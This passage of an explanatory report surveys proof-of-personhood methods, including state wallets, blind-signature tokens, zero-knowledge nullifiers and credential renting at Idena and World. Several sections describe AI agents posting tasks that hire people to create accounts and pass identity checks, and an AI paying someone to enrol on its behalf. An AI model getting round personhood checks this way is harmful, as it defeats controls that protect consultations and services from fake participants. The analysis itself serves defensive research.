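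The condition about re-use is hard to meet. A wallet can generate a separate pseudonym for each service, but under the current concept a user can easily delete one and get another. A service that counts pseudonyms would then count her twice, although the state has registered her only once. The technical framework for the wallets keeps a limited pseudonym as a long-term requirement, but no wallet has implemented it yet.

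Even with that fixed, a PID is unique only within one member state. Someone with ties to both France and Italy may be able to get one from each, and the uniqueness rule doesn't require the two states to compare them. The prototype registry in *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) turns an official identifier into a code and rejects any code already registered. It can guarantee one account per person only if each person has a single, permanent identifier and all the issuers coordinate. A dual national whose two states don't coordinate has two identifiers and so gets two codes.

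How much this matters depends on the use. If 2% of respondents to a consultation had two PIDs and all of them responded twice, the total would be 2% too high. That could swing a close referendum, but the distortion would be far smaller than in the vaping consultation, because nobody can acquire a thousand nationalities. A large attack would need forged papers, a bribed official or a government willing to invent citizens. Merino and Ford consider identity documents "not hard to fake or buy", which may be true of a single document, but someone buying thousands would have to deal with many officials and sellers who might reveal the scheme.

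People outside the EU can use the chip in a biometric passport. The chip contains the holder's details, digitally signed by the issuing state. Self, zkPassport and Rarimo use a phone to read the chip and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the passport is genuine. According to Passport, Self supports over 120 countries, and people have used Rarimo for anonymous voting in Russia, Iran and Georgia.

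A passport proves less about uniqueness than a national register does, because passports are made for crossing borders. Some countries, including Britain and the United States, issue a second one to certain frequent travellers. If a system recognises people by passport number, anyone who renews a passport counts as a new person. Names and dates of birth last longer but are not unique. If 10,000 people share a name and were born across 25,000 dates, about a third of them share both details with somebody else, and a system that relied on those details would refuse them as duplicates. A permanent personal number avoids both problems, but not every state issues one or prints it in the passport. Like the wallets, these systems also exclude anyone without papers.

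### Accounts that are hard to multiply

Many websites want to stop one party from making a million requests but don't need to know that a visitor is unique. It may be enough that each visitor has something an attacker can't easily copy. PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), a design that Mozilla explained in June 2026, uses this idea. Techzine's *Cloudflare and browsers launch PACT to against bot abuse* lists Cloudflare, Firefox, Chrome, Edge and the shopping platform Shopify as its backers.

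In Mozilla's *PACT*, any site where a user has a subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing can act as an "anchor" and give her browser a batch of endorsements. When she visits another site, her browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential from a "moderator", which may be the site itself or a service that several sites share. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts has endorsed her, but not which one. It can then raise or lower her allowance based on her behavior. If she has no suitable endorsement, the site can fall back on a CAPTCHA or a login.

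MoLE, the protocol work behind PACT, is at an early stage. Porcelli describes it as a set of individual internet drafts, which are proposals that no standards body has adopted. One option would let a browser prove that it holds a valid digital identity document, producing a nullifier (a code that exposes repeat use) for each document and period. A state's register could thus serve as one anchor among many.

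Mozilla considers it an advantage that a paid subscription "costs an attacker the same as a real user", while Porcelli treats the same fact as an objection, because they are thinking of different attackers. Suppose a subscription costs £5 a month and a site allows each credential 1,000 pages a day. A company that wants to copy a million pages a day needs 1,000 subscriptions, for £5,000 a month, while a reader needs only one. That may well be enough to deter the company. In a vote, however, rich people can buy more identities at the same price as everyone else. Douceur's attacker with ρ times the resources of an ordinary participant gets ρ identities here too.

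Hiding the anchor makes this worse because the moderator can't tell a strong anchor from a weak one. Mozilla acknowledges that the moderator must therefore set everyone's initial access at the level of the weakest anchor. If the moderator accepts both £5 subscriptions and 10p phone numbers, an attacker can buy phone numbers and get each identity for a fiftieth of the price. Mozilla proposes using encrypted statistics to measure how much abuse comes through each anchor, so that moderators can drop the bad ones. This should help against persistent scraping, but it comes too late for a consultation in which each fake identity acts once.

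An honest user can also end up with several endorsements, from her email provider, her phone company and her newspaper. PACT is a sound design for limiting traffic, and Mozilla doesn't present it as a way to count people.

Human Passport combines several kinds of evidence into a score, in an attempt to get closer to establishing that each user is a different person. Users collect "stamps" for social media accounts, past cryptocurrency transactions, government credentials, biometric checks and other evidence. Its makers developed it to protect a funding scheme in which the number of separate donors affects how much each project receives. They report that over 2.3 million passports have been created, though some may belong to the same person.

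The makers argue that a system with many signals survives the failure of any one of them. That depends on how the scores add up. Suppose a site requires 20 points, and a government credential gives 20 while each online account gives four. If attackers can buy accounts for $1 each, they can buy an identity for $5 without a government credential. A person who already has ten accounts can split them between two identities at no cost, even if the system counts each account only once. A newcomer to the internet with two accounts and no government credential gets eight points and can't pass. Adding the government credential as an option lets more people pass but doesn't make the system harder to cheat.

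### Combining and comparing the methods

The same difficulty arises when a site accepts several of these methods. If it lets people in with either a party token or a passport, one person can get in once with each, because the token contains nothing to compare with the passport. Requiring both would prevent this but exclude anyone who doesn't have both. Encointer is studying whether a combination of methods could reach more people while still resisting Sybil attacks, but it has not settled on a design.

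The table compares the four methods with biometrics. Its entries for uniqueness assume that the holder uses the credential personally.

| Method | Strength of uniqueness | Coverage | Privacy at enrolment | Dependence on one authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous presence | Strong if the count is honest, since a second token takes a second body | Those who can attend; so far, groups of about 7 to 110 | High: no name or scan, though others see who comes | Low: local organisers and witnesses |
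| Vouching | Weak: a second circle of friends is enough | People with connections in the network | Low: reveals relationships, or a face on video | Low, although Proof of Humanity relies on Kleros for disputes |
| State identity | Strong within one well-kept register, weaker across states | Wide, but only people with documents | Low towards the state, which already knows the holder | High: each state controls its own register |
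| Scarce accounts and scores | Weak: costs as much as the cheapest accepted set of accounts | Wide among established internet users | Moderate: uses accounts that people already have | Low if sites accept many providers |
| Biometrics | Strong with a strict threshold and reliable liveness checks | 18 million people for World, 1.34 billion for Aadhaar | Low: requires a body scan, though splitting the codes protects them afterwards | High: one operator usually sets the rules and approves the scanners |

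## How can someone prove personhood without revealing who they are?

Whatever method an issuer uses to establish that Alice is one person, she still has to prove it to websites, and she may not want them to know her name. Suppose she wants to answer her council's consultation on bus routes and post in a forum for people with epilepsy, and both sites ask for proof of personhood. She doesn't want either site to learn who she is, or anyone to discover that the same person used both.

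If the issuer signed a statement that Alice is a real person and she showed it at both sites, the signature would work like a serial number. A digital signature is a long number that only the issuer can produce and anyone can check with the issuer's public key. The one on Alice's statement would differ from everyone else's, so the sites could match it, and the issuer could look up whom it had given it to. *OpenAC* (Eagen, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to systems in which people present individually signed statements.

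Alice can avoid the problem by using tokens that the issuer signs without seeing, or by proving that she holds a credential without showing it.

### Signatures the signer cannot recognise

Chaum's blind signature works like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the issuer's signature onto a slip inside that the issuer never reads. The most widely used version relies on RSA, a method from the 1970s. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses the three so that raising a number to the power e, raising the result to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n (written "mod n") gives back the original number. Anyone who could split n into its two prime factors could calculate d.

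1. Alice's browser picks a long random number, the token, and hashes it (scrambles it by a fixed public rule) into a number h. It also picks a random blinding factor r and sends the issuer b = h · rᵉ mod n.
2. The issuer checks that Alice is entitled to a token and returns bᵈ mod n. This equals hᵈ · r, because the powers e and d cancel out for r.
3. The browser divides by r. That leaves s = hᵈ mod n, the issuer's signature on the token.
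4. Alice sends the token and s to a site, which hashes the token and checks that sᵉ mod n equals h.

With the toy values n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, h = 5 and r = 2, the browser calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends 40 mod 33, which is 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷ mod 33 and returns 28. The browser divides 28 by r to get 14. The site then calculates 14³ = 2,744 and checks that 2,744 mod 33 is 5, the value of h.

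The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. Even if they pool their records, they can't tell that the two pairs belong together, because h = 10 with r = 16 would also have produced 7. Every possible token has exactly one blinding factor that fits what the issuer saw, so more computing power wouldn't help them match the pairs. Real systems use an n of more than 600 digits.

### Tokens on the web

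Privacy Pass is an internet standard for requesting and spending such tokens. In IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), a draft of the standard, the browser requests a page and the site replies with a challenge that names an issuer. The browser then sends a suitable token if it has one, or first gets one or more from the issuer. Porcelli notes that Apple and Cloudflare already use Privacy Pass, but that its issuers vouch only that a puzzle was solved or a device is genuine, not that the user is a person.

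Porcelli's Clear Human Web adds an issuer that checks the identification data in a European wallet. The design aims at five properties:

| Property | What it means for Alice |
|---|---|
| Admission by persons | A person with state identification data vouches for every visit, and for every site |
| No identity | No site, issuer or state learns what she reads |
| Unlinkability | Nobody can connect two of her visits, even if sites and issuers pool their records |
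| Bounded multiplicity | She can appear on a site as at most k visitors per period, ideally one |
| Delegation tolerance | She may let a program use her quota |

Once per period, which Porcelli calls an epoch, Alice's browser requests a refill of tokens from the issuer. Her wallet must prove that it holds valid identification data, without revealing her name or any other detail, and supply a pseudonym it generated for this issuer. The issuer then signs k blinded tokens and records only the pseudonym and the number of refills.

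When Alice opens the consultation, the council's site sends a challenge listing the issuers it accepts. Her browser repeats the request with a token attached. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it can do offline, and confirms that nobody has spent the token there before. It then opens a session in which she can read and write without further tokens. At the forum, her browser spends a different token, a random number unrelated to the one the council received. The issuer changes its key at the end of each epoch, so leftover tokens expire.

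If a site accepts m issuers with quotas k₁ to kₘ, the number of visitors that Alice can be on that site in one epoch is

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ.

With two issuers and quotas of 40 and 60, Alice can open 100 sessions. If the site allows ten pages a minute and ends each session after half an hour, she can load 30,000 pages, so a company would need 34 people's quotas to copy a million pages in an epoch. The limit is useful against crawlers but nearly useless for the consultation, where Alice could respond 100 times. A lower quota would help, but the issuer can't see where she uses her tokens, so the same quota has to cover all her browsing. Porcelli expects issuers to set it well above what reading requires, and accepts that comments and votes need a pseudonym for each site, which blind tokens don't provide.

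The bound also holds only if every accepted issuer is honest and each person has only one pseudonym at each issuer. An issuer that signs without checking admits unlimited machines to every site that trusts it. Today's wallets do not enforce the limit of one pseudonym. Users can hold several at once, and one phone may contain more than one wallet. With five pseudonyms at each issuer, Alice could open 500 sessions instead of 100. The issuer could count identity credentials instead of pseudonyms, but it would have to recognise her credential at each refill, which would stop working once wallets showed each copy of a credential only once.

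Another weakness of stored tokens is that each site keeps its own list of spent tokens, so a dishonest site can take a token that a visitor has just spent there and use it to open a session elsewhere. Porcelli observes that this counts against the visitor's limit at the other site and reveals nothing about her. But a news site with 90,835 visitors could open 90,835 sessions at the council's consultation, each with a genuine token. The council could prevent this by accepting only tokens bound to its own name, but Alice would then have to refill when she visits, which would tell the issuer the time of her visit.

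### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Garg and Montgomery, in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph*, list three requirements. An honest prover must succeed almost every time, a dishonest prover must almost never get a false statement accepted, and the verifier must learn nothing about the secret behind the proof.

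A protocol devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr meets all these requirements, even though they seem to conflict. In a small example, Alice wants to show that she knows a secret x for which 2ˣ mod 23, the remainder after dividing 2ˣ by 23, is 13. Her secret is 7, which is easy to find here but infeasible to find with the numbers that real systems use. She picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ mod 23, which is 9. The site replies with a random challenge, 3. Alice computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends its remainder after division by 11, which is 4, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic. The site checks that 2⁴ mod 23 equals 9 × 13³ mod 23, and both are 16.

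Anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the opening number 9 could calculate x from the difference between the answers. Somebody who doesn't know x can therefore answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges, and real systems have so many that guessing has almost no chance of working. The site learns nothing about x, because anyone can fake an equally good record of the exchange without knowing x, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating the opening number from them. The live exchange is convincing only because Alice had to send her opening number before she saw the challenge.

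Proof of personhood applies the same principle to a longer statement. When Alice enrols, her phone picks a long random secret and sends the issuer a sealed version of it, which the issuer signs. At the council's site, her phone then proves that she knows a secret with a valid signature from this issuer, and that she has correctly calculated the code

nullifier = F(secret, site's name).

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret. Suppose Alice's nullifier for the council's site is 7c1e. If she tries to open a second account there, the secret and the site's name are the same, so she gets 7c1e again and the site rejects it. She can't make up another nullifier because the proof also shows that it was calculated correctly. The forum has a different name, so her nullifier there is 90ab. Even if the two sites compare lists, they can't tell without her secret that 7c1e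 and 90ab come from one person. The issuer can't tell either, as long as it never saw the secret. For example, Wang and colleagues' BioBind gives the enrolment station only a hash of the secret, so the station can't calculate anyone's nullifiers.

MoLE, the protocol work behind PACT, calculates the nullifier from the credential's secret and the period, without the site's name. Porcelli objects that each person then has one nullifier per period for the whole web, so either sites can recognise her by it or she can use it at only one site. If the formula does include the site's name, Alice's browser must take that name from the address of the page she is on. If it accepted whatever name a site supplied, the forum could supply the council's name and receive 7c1e.

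The secret has to be unguessable. If F used a nine-digit identity number instead, a site could try all one billion possibilities in about 17 minutes at a million guesses per second. Vozda and colleagues start from an official identifier and prevent such guessing by requiring several servers to take part in each calculation. This doesn't stop the issuer, which knows the identifiers and can submit them itself. The researchers' prototype takes about 65 seconds to construct a proof on a desktop computer.

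*SyRA* (2025) offers another way to start from an identity number. Several issuers jointly turn the number into a secret key, and the same number always produces the same key. Alice can then create one pseudonym for each site by herself and sign messages under it. The issuers don't need to keep records of past users. If Alice loses her phone and enrols again with a new random secret, she gets new nullifiers and can open a second account everywhere, unless the issuer cancels her old credential. Under SyRA she would get her old key back instead, but this also means she can't easily replace a key that a thief has copied. If enough of the issuers colluded, they could calculate everybody's key.

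Porcelli considers the zero-knowledge proof route ideal because it allows one identity per person per site and needs no token issuer. European wallets can't support it yet. Longfellow, the published design for their zero-knowledge proofs, takes under a second on a phone but always discloses at least one attribute. Neither of the EU's specifications for such proofs includes pseudonyms, and the reference wallet app doesn't enable zero-knowledge proofs.

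### Proving that others vouch for you

A nullifier lets the forum limit Alice to one account but doesn't give it a reason to trust her. Choudhuri and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of credential. An authority issues a personhood credential, which attests that Alice is unique and may include basic attributes such as her age. Other people issue relationship credentials, which record their dealings with her.

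Their framework defines security by comparison with an ideal functionality, an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does the whole job. The definition covers resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood, and unlinkability across contexts. They give efficient protocols that meet this definition, so an attacker can do no more against a protocol than against the imaginary party. This is a stronger result than showing that known attacks fail. But the framework relies on trusted authorities to attest to each person's uniqueness, so it can't correct an authority that enrols someone twice.

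Garg and Montgomery, who helped create the framework, give two examples of what the combination allows. A cryptographer could prove that at least four people with valid credentials have endorsed her work, without revealing who they are. A developer of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, could prove that two chains of acquaintance, each at most five steps long, connect him to its founder, Linus Torvalds. He would keep the chains secret because an attacker could use them to work out whom to deceive.

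The interest in Linux comes from an attack on XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* reports that a fictitious developer, most likely created by a state actor, took two years to gain control of the program and nearly spread malicious code through it. Kernel developers already need two colleagues to sign their cryptographic keys, but the list of who signed for whom is public. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) proposed private proofs to kernel developers at a conference in Prague in October.

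A requirement to meet other developers would have made the XZ attack harder, but it probably would not have stopped a state, which can send someone to conferences for two years. How much a relationship credential proves also depends on how people issue it. At a one-day trial, 200 attendees made over 650 connections with one another, or six or seven each on average, and over 250 with AI agents. LF Decentralized Trust's design allows an AI agent to issue relationship credentials on its owner's behalf, so some endorsements may not reflect any human's judgement.

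Such proofs can also reveal more than they appear to. If only five cryptographers hold the required credentials, a proof that four of them endorsed Alice shows that at most one of them did not, even though it names no one.

### What still gives Alice away

Neither route hides Alice's network address. The council and the forum may both see the same address within a minute of each other, and her internet provider can see that she contacted an issuer and then both sites. Porcelli suggests Tor, which relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin. Porcelli also notes that sites already challenge Tor users more often than other visitors, a problem Privacy Pass was originally designed to solve.

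The timing of refills can also help identify a token's user. If 50,000 people refill in an epoch, a token could belong to any of them. But if Alice refills two seconds before somebody opens the forum, and only two other people refilled in that minute, an issuer that compares records with the forum can narrow the visitor down to three people. Browsers can avoid this by refilling well in advance, but that lets dishonest sites reuse the stored tokens.

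Each token also shows who issued it. If issuers are national, the forum can see which country vouched for Alice, and that could single her out if she is the only member from Malta. Researchers are working on ways to hide the issuer among all those a site accepts. A dishonest issuer could also identify people by signing each person's tokens with a different key. Porcelli's browser prevents this by using only the key the issuer has published for everyone.

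Blindness also depends on Alice's own software. If the issuer supplied the app and could predict its supposedly random blinding factors, it could undo the blinding and recognise her tokens later.

The EU's wallets have a subtler problem, because credential issuers could help sites identify users. The wallets are due to receive credentials in batches of single-use copies, so that sites can't match one copy with another. Each copy hides details such as the holder's name by hashing them with random numbers called salts, which the issuer chooses. An issuer that stored every copy could always trace people by comparing records with sites, but it would have to keep a great deal of data and contact the sites each time. *Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) shows a much more discreet method, in which the issuer deviates from the protocol in a way that users can't detect, and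 any site with a short tracing key can then identify them. The issuer could encrypt each person's identifying number and use the result as a salt, which would look random to the user but which a site with the key could decrypt. Burmeister and colleagues also propose lightweight changes that provably prevent such attacks. They do not report that any government has carried one out.

The attack matters most when people show wallet credentials directly to sites. In Porcelli's design, only the token issuer sees the credential. The issuer cannot hide a mark in the token, because Alice's browser chooses the random number and each number has only one valid signature under a properly made RSA key. In the proof route, Alice shows neither the salts nor the signature.

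Alice's behaviour can identify her even if all of this works. If she complains about the same bus stop under two aliases, cryptography can't stop someone from linking them. Parity, which develops a one-alias-per-context system for the Polkadot blockchain, lists behavioural correlation among the leaks that applications still have to deal with.

### Can AI pass in person or break the cryptography?

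Adler and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems can't get or forge personhood credentials because they can't pass as people offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography.

The offline claim protects enrolment only if someone or something reliable examines the applicant in person. Orbs and pseudonym parties rely on the claim directly. An app that reads passport chips relies on an examination that happened years earlier, if at all, and the Proof of Humanity registry accepts a video. The claim still looks sound where applicants appear in person, but it doesn't establish that each person enrols only once, and an AI may be able to pay someone to visit an Orb on its behalf.

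The claim about cryptography has become outdated faster. Adler and colleagues wrote that cryptography relies on problems such as factoring very large numbers, and that no human or AI knew an efficient way to solve some of them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack was easy to verify because it took only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone could run the code.

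On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI made a more serious announcement (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

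The companies named no algorithm, so their statement does not show that any personhood scheme is broken. It does mean that "AI cannot break strong cryptography" no longer works as a general premise. An issuer now needs evidence about the particular algorithms it uses. Most of the schemes described here use algorithms that are not post-quantum:

| Scheme | What its security relies on | Post-quantum? |
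|---|---|---|
| Porcelli's tokens | RSA | No |
| Batch-issued EU wallet credentials | ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves | No |
| *SyRA* | Pairings, a special operation on elliptic curves | No |
| Vozda and colleagues' registry | UltraPlonk proofs, which also use pairings | No |

Longfellow proofs have the same limitation because they prove possession of a credential that the issuer signed with ECDSA. By contrast, World's method of splitting iris codes among several parties doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem, although the connections that carry the shares need ordinary encryption.

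If somebody broke one of these algorithms, the damage would depend on the scheme. An attacker who worked out the issuer's RSA key could produce unlimited valid tokens, and the issuer couldn't spot the forgeries because it can't recognise its genuine signatures either. Alice's past visits would remain private, since the blinded values the issuer saw fit every token equally. With SyRA, the attacker could probably also link pseudonyms that people had used years before, because their unlinkability depends on the same kind of hard problem. The issuer could stop further forgery by switching algorithms, but that wouldn't protect pseudonyms that sites had already stored.

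Switching to post-quantum cryptography is harder for these schemes than for ordinary websites because NIST's post-quantum standards cover key exchange and ordinary signatures, but not blind signatures or anonymous credentials. Issuers therefore have no standard replacement to adopt. *PCC* (2026) presents a post-quantum credential design and proves that it is secure against quantum attackers if its components are. The proof doesn't establish this security for the specific components and settings used in the paper's performance tests.

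The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), sees an advantage in AI finding attacks now, while the world is already replacing RSA and elliptic curves, because they can expose weak candidates before everyone depends on them. The case of HAWK supports this view, but it also shows that a scheme designed to resist quantum computers isn't necessarily safe.

Changing keys often gives an issuer some protection in the meantime. If extracting a private key took three months and the issuer replaced its key every month, each key would expire before an attacker could use it. Monthly replacement would not protect against an attack that took an hour.

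## What happens when a credential is rented out or handed to an AI agent?

Strong cryptography can stop a thief from using Alice's credential, but not a person or program she has allowed to use it. Suppose she tells her AI assistant to answer the council's consultation on bus routes for her. Her neighbour Ben accepts $12 from a property developer to let the developer's program answer in his place. The council's website receives two valid proofs with different nullifiers. It can't detect that Alice delegated her credential and Ben rented his out, because the proofs contain no information about whose wishes each program follows.

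*zk-X509* (2026), a design for proving identity on a blockchain with existing digital certificates, treats credential sharing as a limit of every credential system, including biometric ones. For example, someone who gets a credential by having their iris scanned can still lend that credential. A holder can approve single requests on someone else's behalf, or give them full control by handing over the private key (the secret number that controls the credential). No cryptographic mechanism can stop a willing holder from doing either, and nobody has found a way to prevent it fully while preserving privacy.

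### How Idena filled up with rented people

The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a blockchain started in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles at the same time. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures that told a story in one order but not in another, and was made by another participant from a random pair of words. Newcomers could vote after passing two of these sessions and reached full "human" status after four.

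Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, report that no bots managed to create fake accounts this way up to May 2022. The time limit also made it hard for one person to hold several accounts. They estimate anecdotally that a few quick solvers held two and very few held three.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the private key could withdraw the stake, which destroyed the account, so a buyer risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and doing this after the sale. This worked well enough that organisers paid people for their time instead of buying their accounts.

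The first signs appeared in the public transaction record. Groups of accounts sent their rewards to the same wallet at the same moment, and the money then went to a currency exchange and never came back. There were also modified copies of Idena's software that hid the private key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the tests for pay in local currency or found others to do so.

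The business was profitable because the rewards were far above local wages. An account earned a median of $14 per round, with a range from $1.60 to $98. Ohlhaver and colleagues assume a round took about 15 minutes, which works out to $56 an hour, compared with median hourly wages of roughly $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. Elsewhere they estimate 30 minutes, which lowers the rate to $28 an hour, but an operator could still pay the local wage and keep most of the reward.

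Idena couldn't count these pools because each account ran on its own computer, or node, with its own internet address. To make them visible, Idena began letting accounts join declared pools in March 2021. Accounts in a declared pool could share one node, but the whole pool had only one vote. Operators accepted this because sharing a node cut their costs. From June 2021 to May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

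Once pools were declared, Ohlhaver and colleagues could examine by hand the transactions of all 31 that had ever held more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operator had the members' private keys. In all 31, different accounts had joined or closed at the same time or in immediate succession. The stakes of closed accounts ended up with the operator. In nearly every pool, members had also sent the operator rewards they had earned before joining. Joining a pool didn't require anyone to give up a key, so pool membership alone does not explain these patterns.

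Money transfers between the 31 pools suggested that some had the same operator, leaving 23 separate entities. In May 2022, these 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts.

The concentration is well established, because even if every pool had its own operator, 31 operators would have held the same 40% of the accounts. Separate operators are possible, since two pools that send each other money might only be trading partners. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out 84 smaller pools with another 21.5% of the accounts.

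The evidence is weaker for Ohlhaver and colleagues' conclusion that the people behind the accounts were "puppets" who didn't understand what they had given up. They rely partly on having found no advertisements for key-keeping services, no lawsuits and no complaints from members on the community's forums. But someone paid a few dollars in cash to solve picture puzzles may have no reason to complain on a cryptocurrency forum, whether or not she understands the arrangement. There is also some direct evidence. Operators in Russia and Indonesia who ran about 14% of all accounts said that they paid people to take the tests, and an Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part. The doubt hardly matters for a system that counts votes, because the operator controls the account whether the helper was well informed or duped.

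Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own some of its currency. As the founder, Nikulin has little reason to exaggerate how badly Idena failed, though he may have some reason to make its later reforms look necessary.

Of the five claims, humanness and uniqueness mostly held at Idena. Presence held for two minutes every few weeks, and authorisation failed the rest of the time, when the operators had the keys.

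### Idena's reply

Idena switched from paying members for the age of their identity to paying them according to their stake. *IIP-4* (2022), written in March by a developer who signs as midenaio, proposed making payments proportional to the stake raised to the power 0.9. In July, midenaio's *IIP-5* (2022) extended the formula to the rewards for running a node. Pools cashed out their earnings, so their accounts had small stakes and would now earn less. The change also gave independent members a reason to come back, because equal rewards hadn't covered the $7 to $10 a month it cost to rent a node.

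Idena weakened the pools by giving up equal rewards and paying people nearly in proportion to their stakes. Doubling a stake multiplies the reward by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. In a model of one past round, solo node operators' share of these rewards rose from 5.5% to 21.6%, while the share of the large pools' own nodes fell from 47% to 32%. The average reward for the 419 solo operators with the smallest stakes fell from 46 coins to 44, while the average for 22 with large stakes rose from 47 to 1,670.

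The network kept equal votes for nodes, and the rule of one vote per pool had limited the large pools' voting power. In May 2022 they had 61% of the accounts but about 2.4% of the votes. However, operators had declared their pools only because it saved them money. An operator who cared more about votes could have left the accounts undeclared, and each would have looked like an independent person.

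After the reforms, two of the three largest networks closed down, but other people found new ways to profit. *IIP-12* (midenaio, 2023) describes members who accepted an invitation from a wealthy member, earned the bonus, closed the identity to withdraw the money and then looked for another invitation. KarmaHQ calls Idena "puppet-resistant" in its profile of the project. That may fairly describe the incentives, but a formula based on stakes can't detect that someone is acting for somebody else.

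### What a rented person costs

Evidence about trade in World IDs is thinner. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* covers a Chinese outlet's 2023 report that merchants in Cambodia were offering iris scans for less than $30. The outlet didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had enrolled with them. Worldcoin denied having a problem with iris scans on the black market but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud in which World IDs went to someone else's app.

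In April 2026 the pseudonymous blockchain investigator ZachXBT similarly alleged that a black market in verified accounts had undermined World's aim of proving humanity, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million*, a weak second-hand source, gives a price of as little as fifty cents for an account that had passed an identity check. An identity check isn't necessarily an Orb scan, so this may not be the price of a unique-person credential.

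RentAHuman is a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible there on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted through software interfaces meant for programs. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automated posting, since a program can also use an ordinary browser. It isn't a lower bound on posting by AI, because a person can use the same interfaces. The marketplace's records can't show how many tasks AI agents posted, because they label 300 of the 303 posters "human", including the posters of all 99 tasks.

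The median price was $25 per worker across all tasks on the site, including harmless ones, so it isn't the going rate for fraud. Some tasks offered $12 to $15 per account for creating email and phone accounts for someone else, for up to 100 workers. Others offered $3 to $5 for signing up to a cryptocurrency exchange and passing its identity check, which is probably the closest example in the sample to renting out a personhood credential.

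These are asking prices, and few of the deals went through. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share of places filled at 0.8%, although another count in their paper implies about 2.4%. Some posters may also have got work done without paying. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, did it, sent proof, and never heard back.

Workers may also have to reveal their identity or location, or use a personal account, to prove they did a job. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found such requirements when examining 981 listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The advertised price doesn't show these burdens, and people who mind them will presumably want more money.

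### When renting pays

If a site allows *k* accounts per credential, an attacker who wants *n* accounts must rent *n*/*k* credentials, rounded up. At a price *p* for each, the cost is about *pn*/*k*. For the 90,835 flagged responses in the vaping consultation, the reported prices give:

| Price per credential | One response each | Ten responses each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (alleged price of a checked World account, 2026) | $45,418 | $4,542 |
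| $12 (low offer for creating an account, 2026) | $1,090,020 | $109,008 |
| $30 (upper end of the reported iris-scan price, 2023) | $2,725,050 | $272,520 |

Paid CAPTCHA solvers would have charged at most $454 for the same number, so even the cheapest credential, limited to one response, raises the cost a hundredfold. The ten-response column shows how quickly that advantage shrinks when each credential allows more responses.

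Recruiting so many people would be harder than it looks from the table. The Indonesian pool at Idena peaked at just over 1,400 accounts, and this campaign would have needed 65 times as many people. It would have had to offer more as it ran out of people willing to take $12, and any recruit could have told a journalist about it.

An attacker pays less per account by using a rented credential on many sites. A $12 credential that opens one account on each of 20 sites costs 60 cents per account. The sites cannot detect this reuse because Ben's nullifier is different on each one, the same property that protects Alice's privacy.

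Whether renting a credential pays depends on what an account is worth. A $12 credential loses money if it's used to claim one shop's $10 new-customer discount, but makes money if it's used to claim the same discount at ten shops. A $12 price would deter a spammer who makes $1 from each account before losing it. It wouldn't deter a ticket tout who expects a $50 profit, and neither would the price of solving a CAPTCHA.

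The price a holder charges depends on what he gives up. If Ben would use up his only vote in his own town by renting out his credential, he may charge a lot of money. Someone on another continent loses nothing by selling a vote in a British consultation on vapes, so he can sell it cheaply. Accepting only British credentials would exclude these sellers, along with any British citizens who have enrolled only abroad.

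### Making credentials harder to pass on

If a credential expires, its buyer needs the holder's help to renew it. Shortening its life from a year to a month means the buyer needs that help twelve times as often, but honest holders also have to renew twelve times as often. Idena's holders had to prove themselves again every few weeks, and the operators paid them to do it. Expiry also does little to stop an attacker who needs the credential for only one afternoon.

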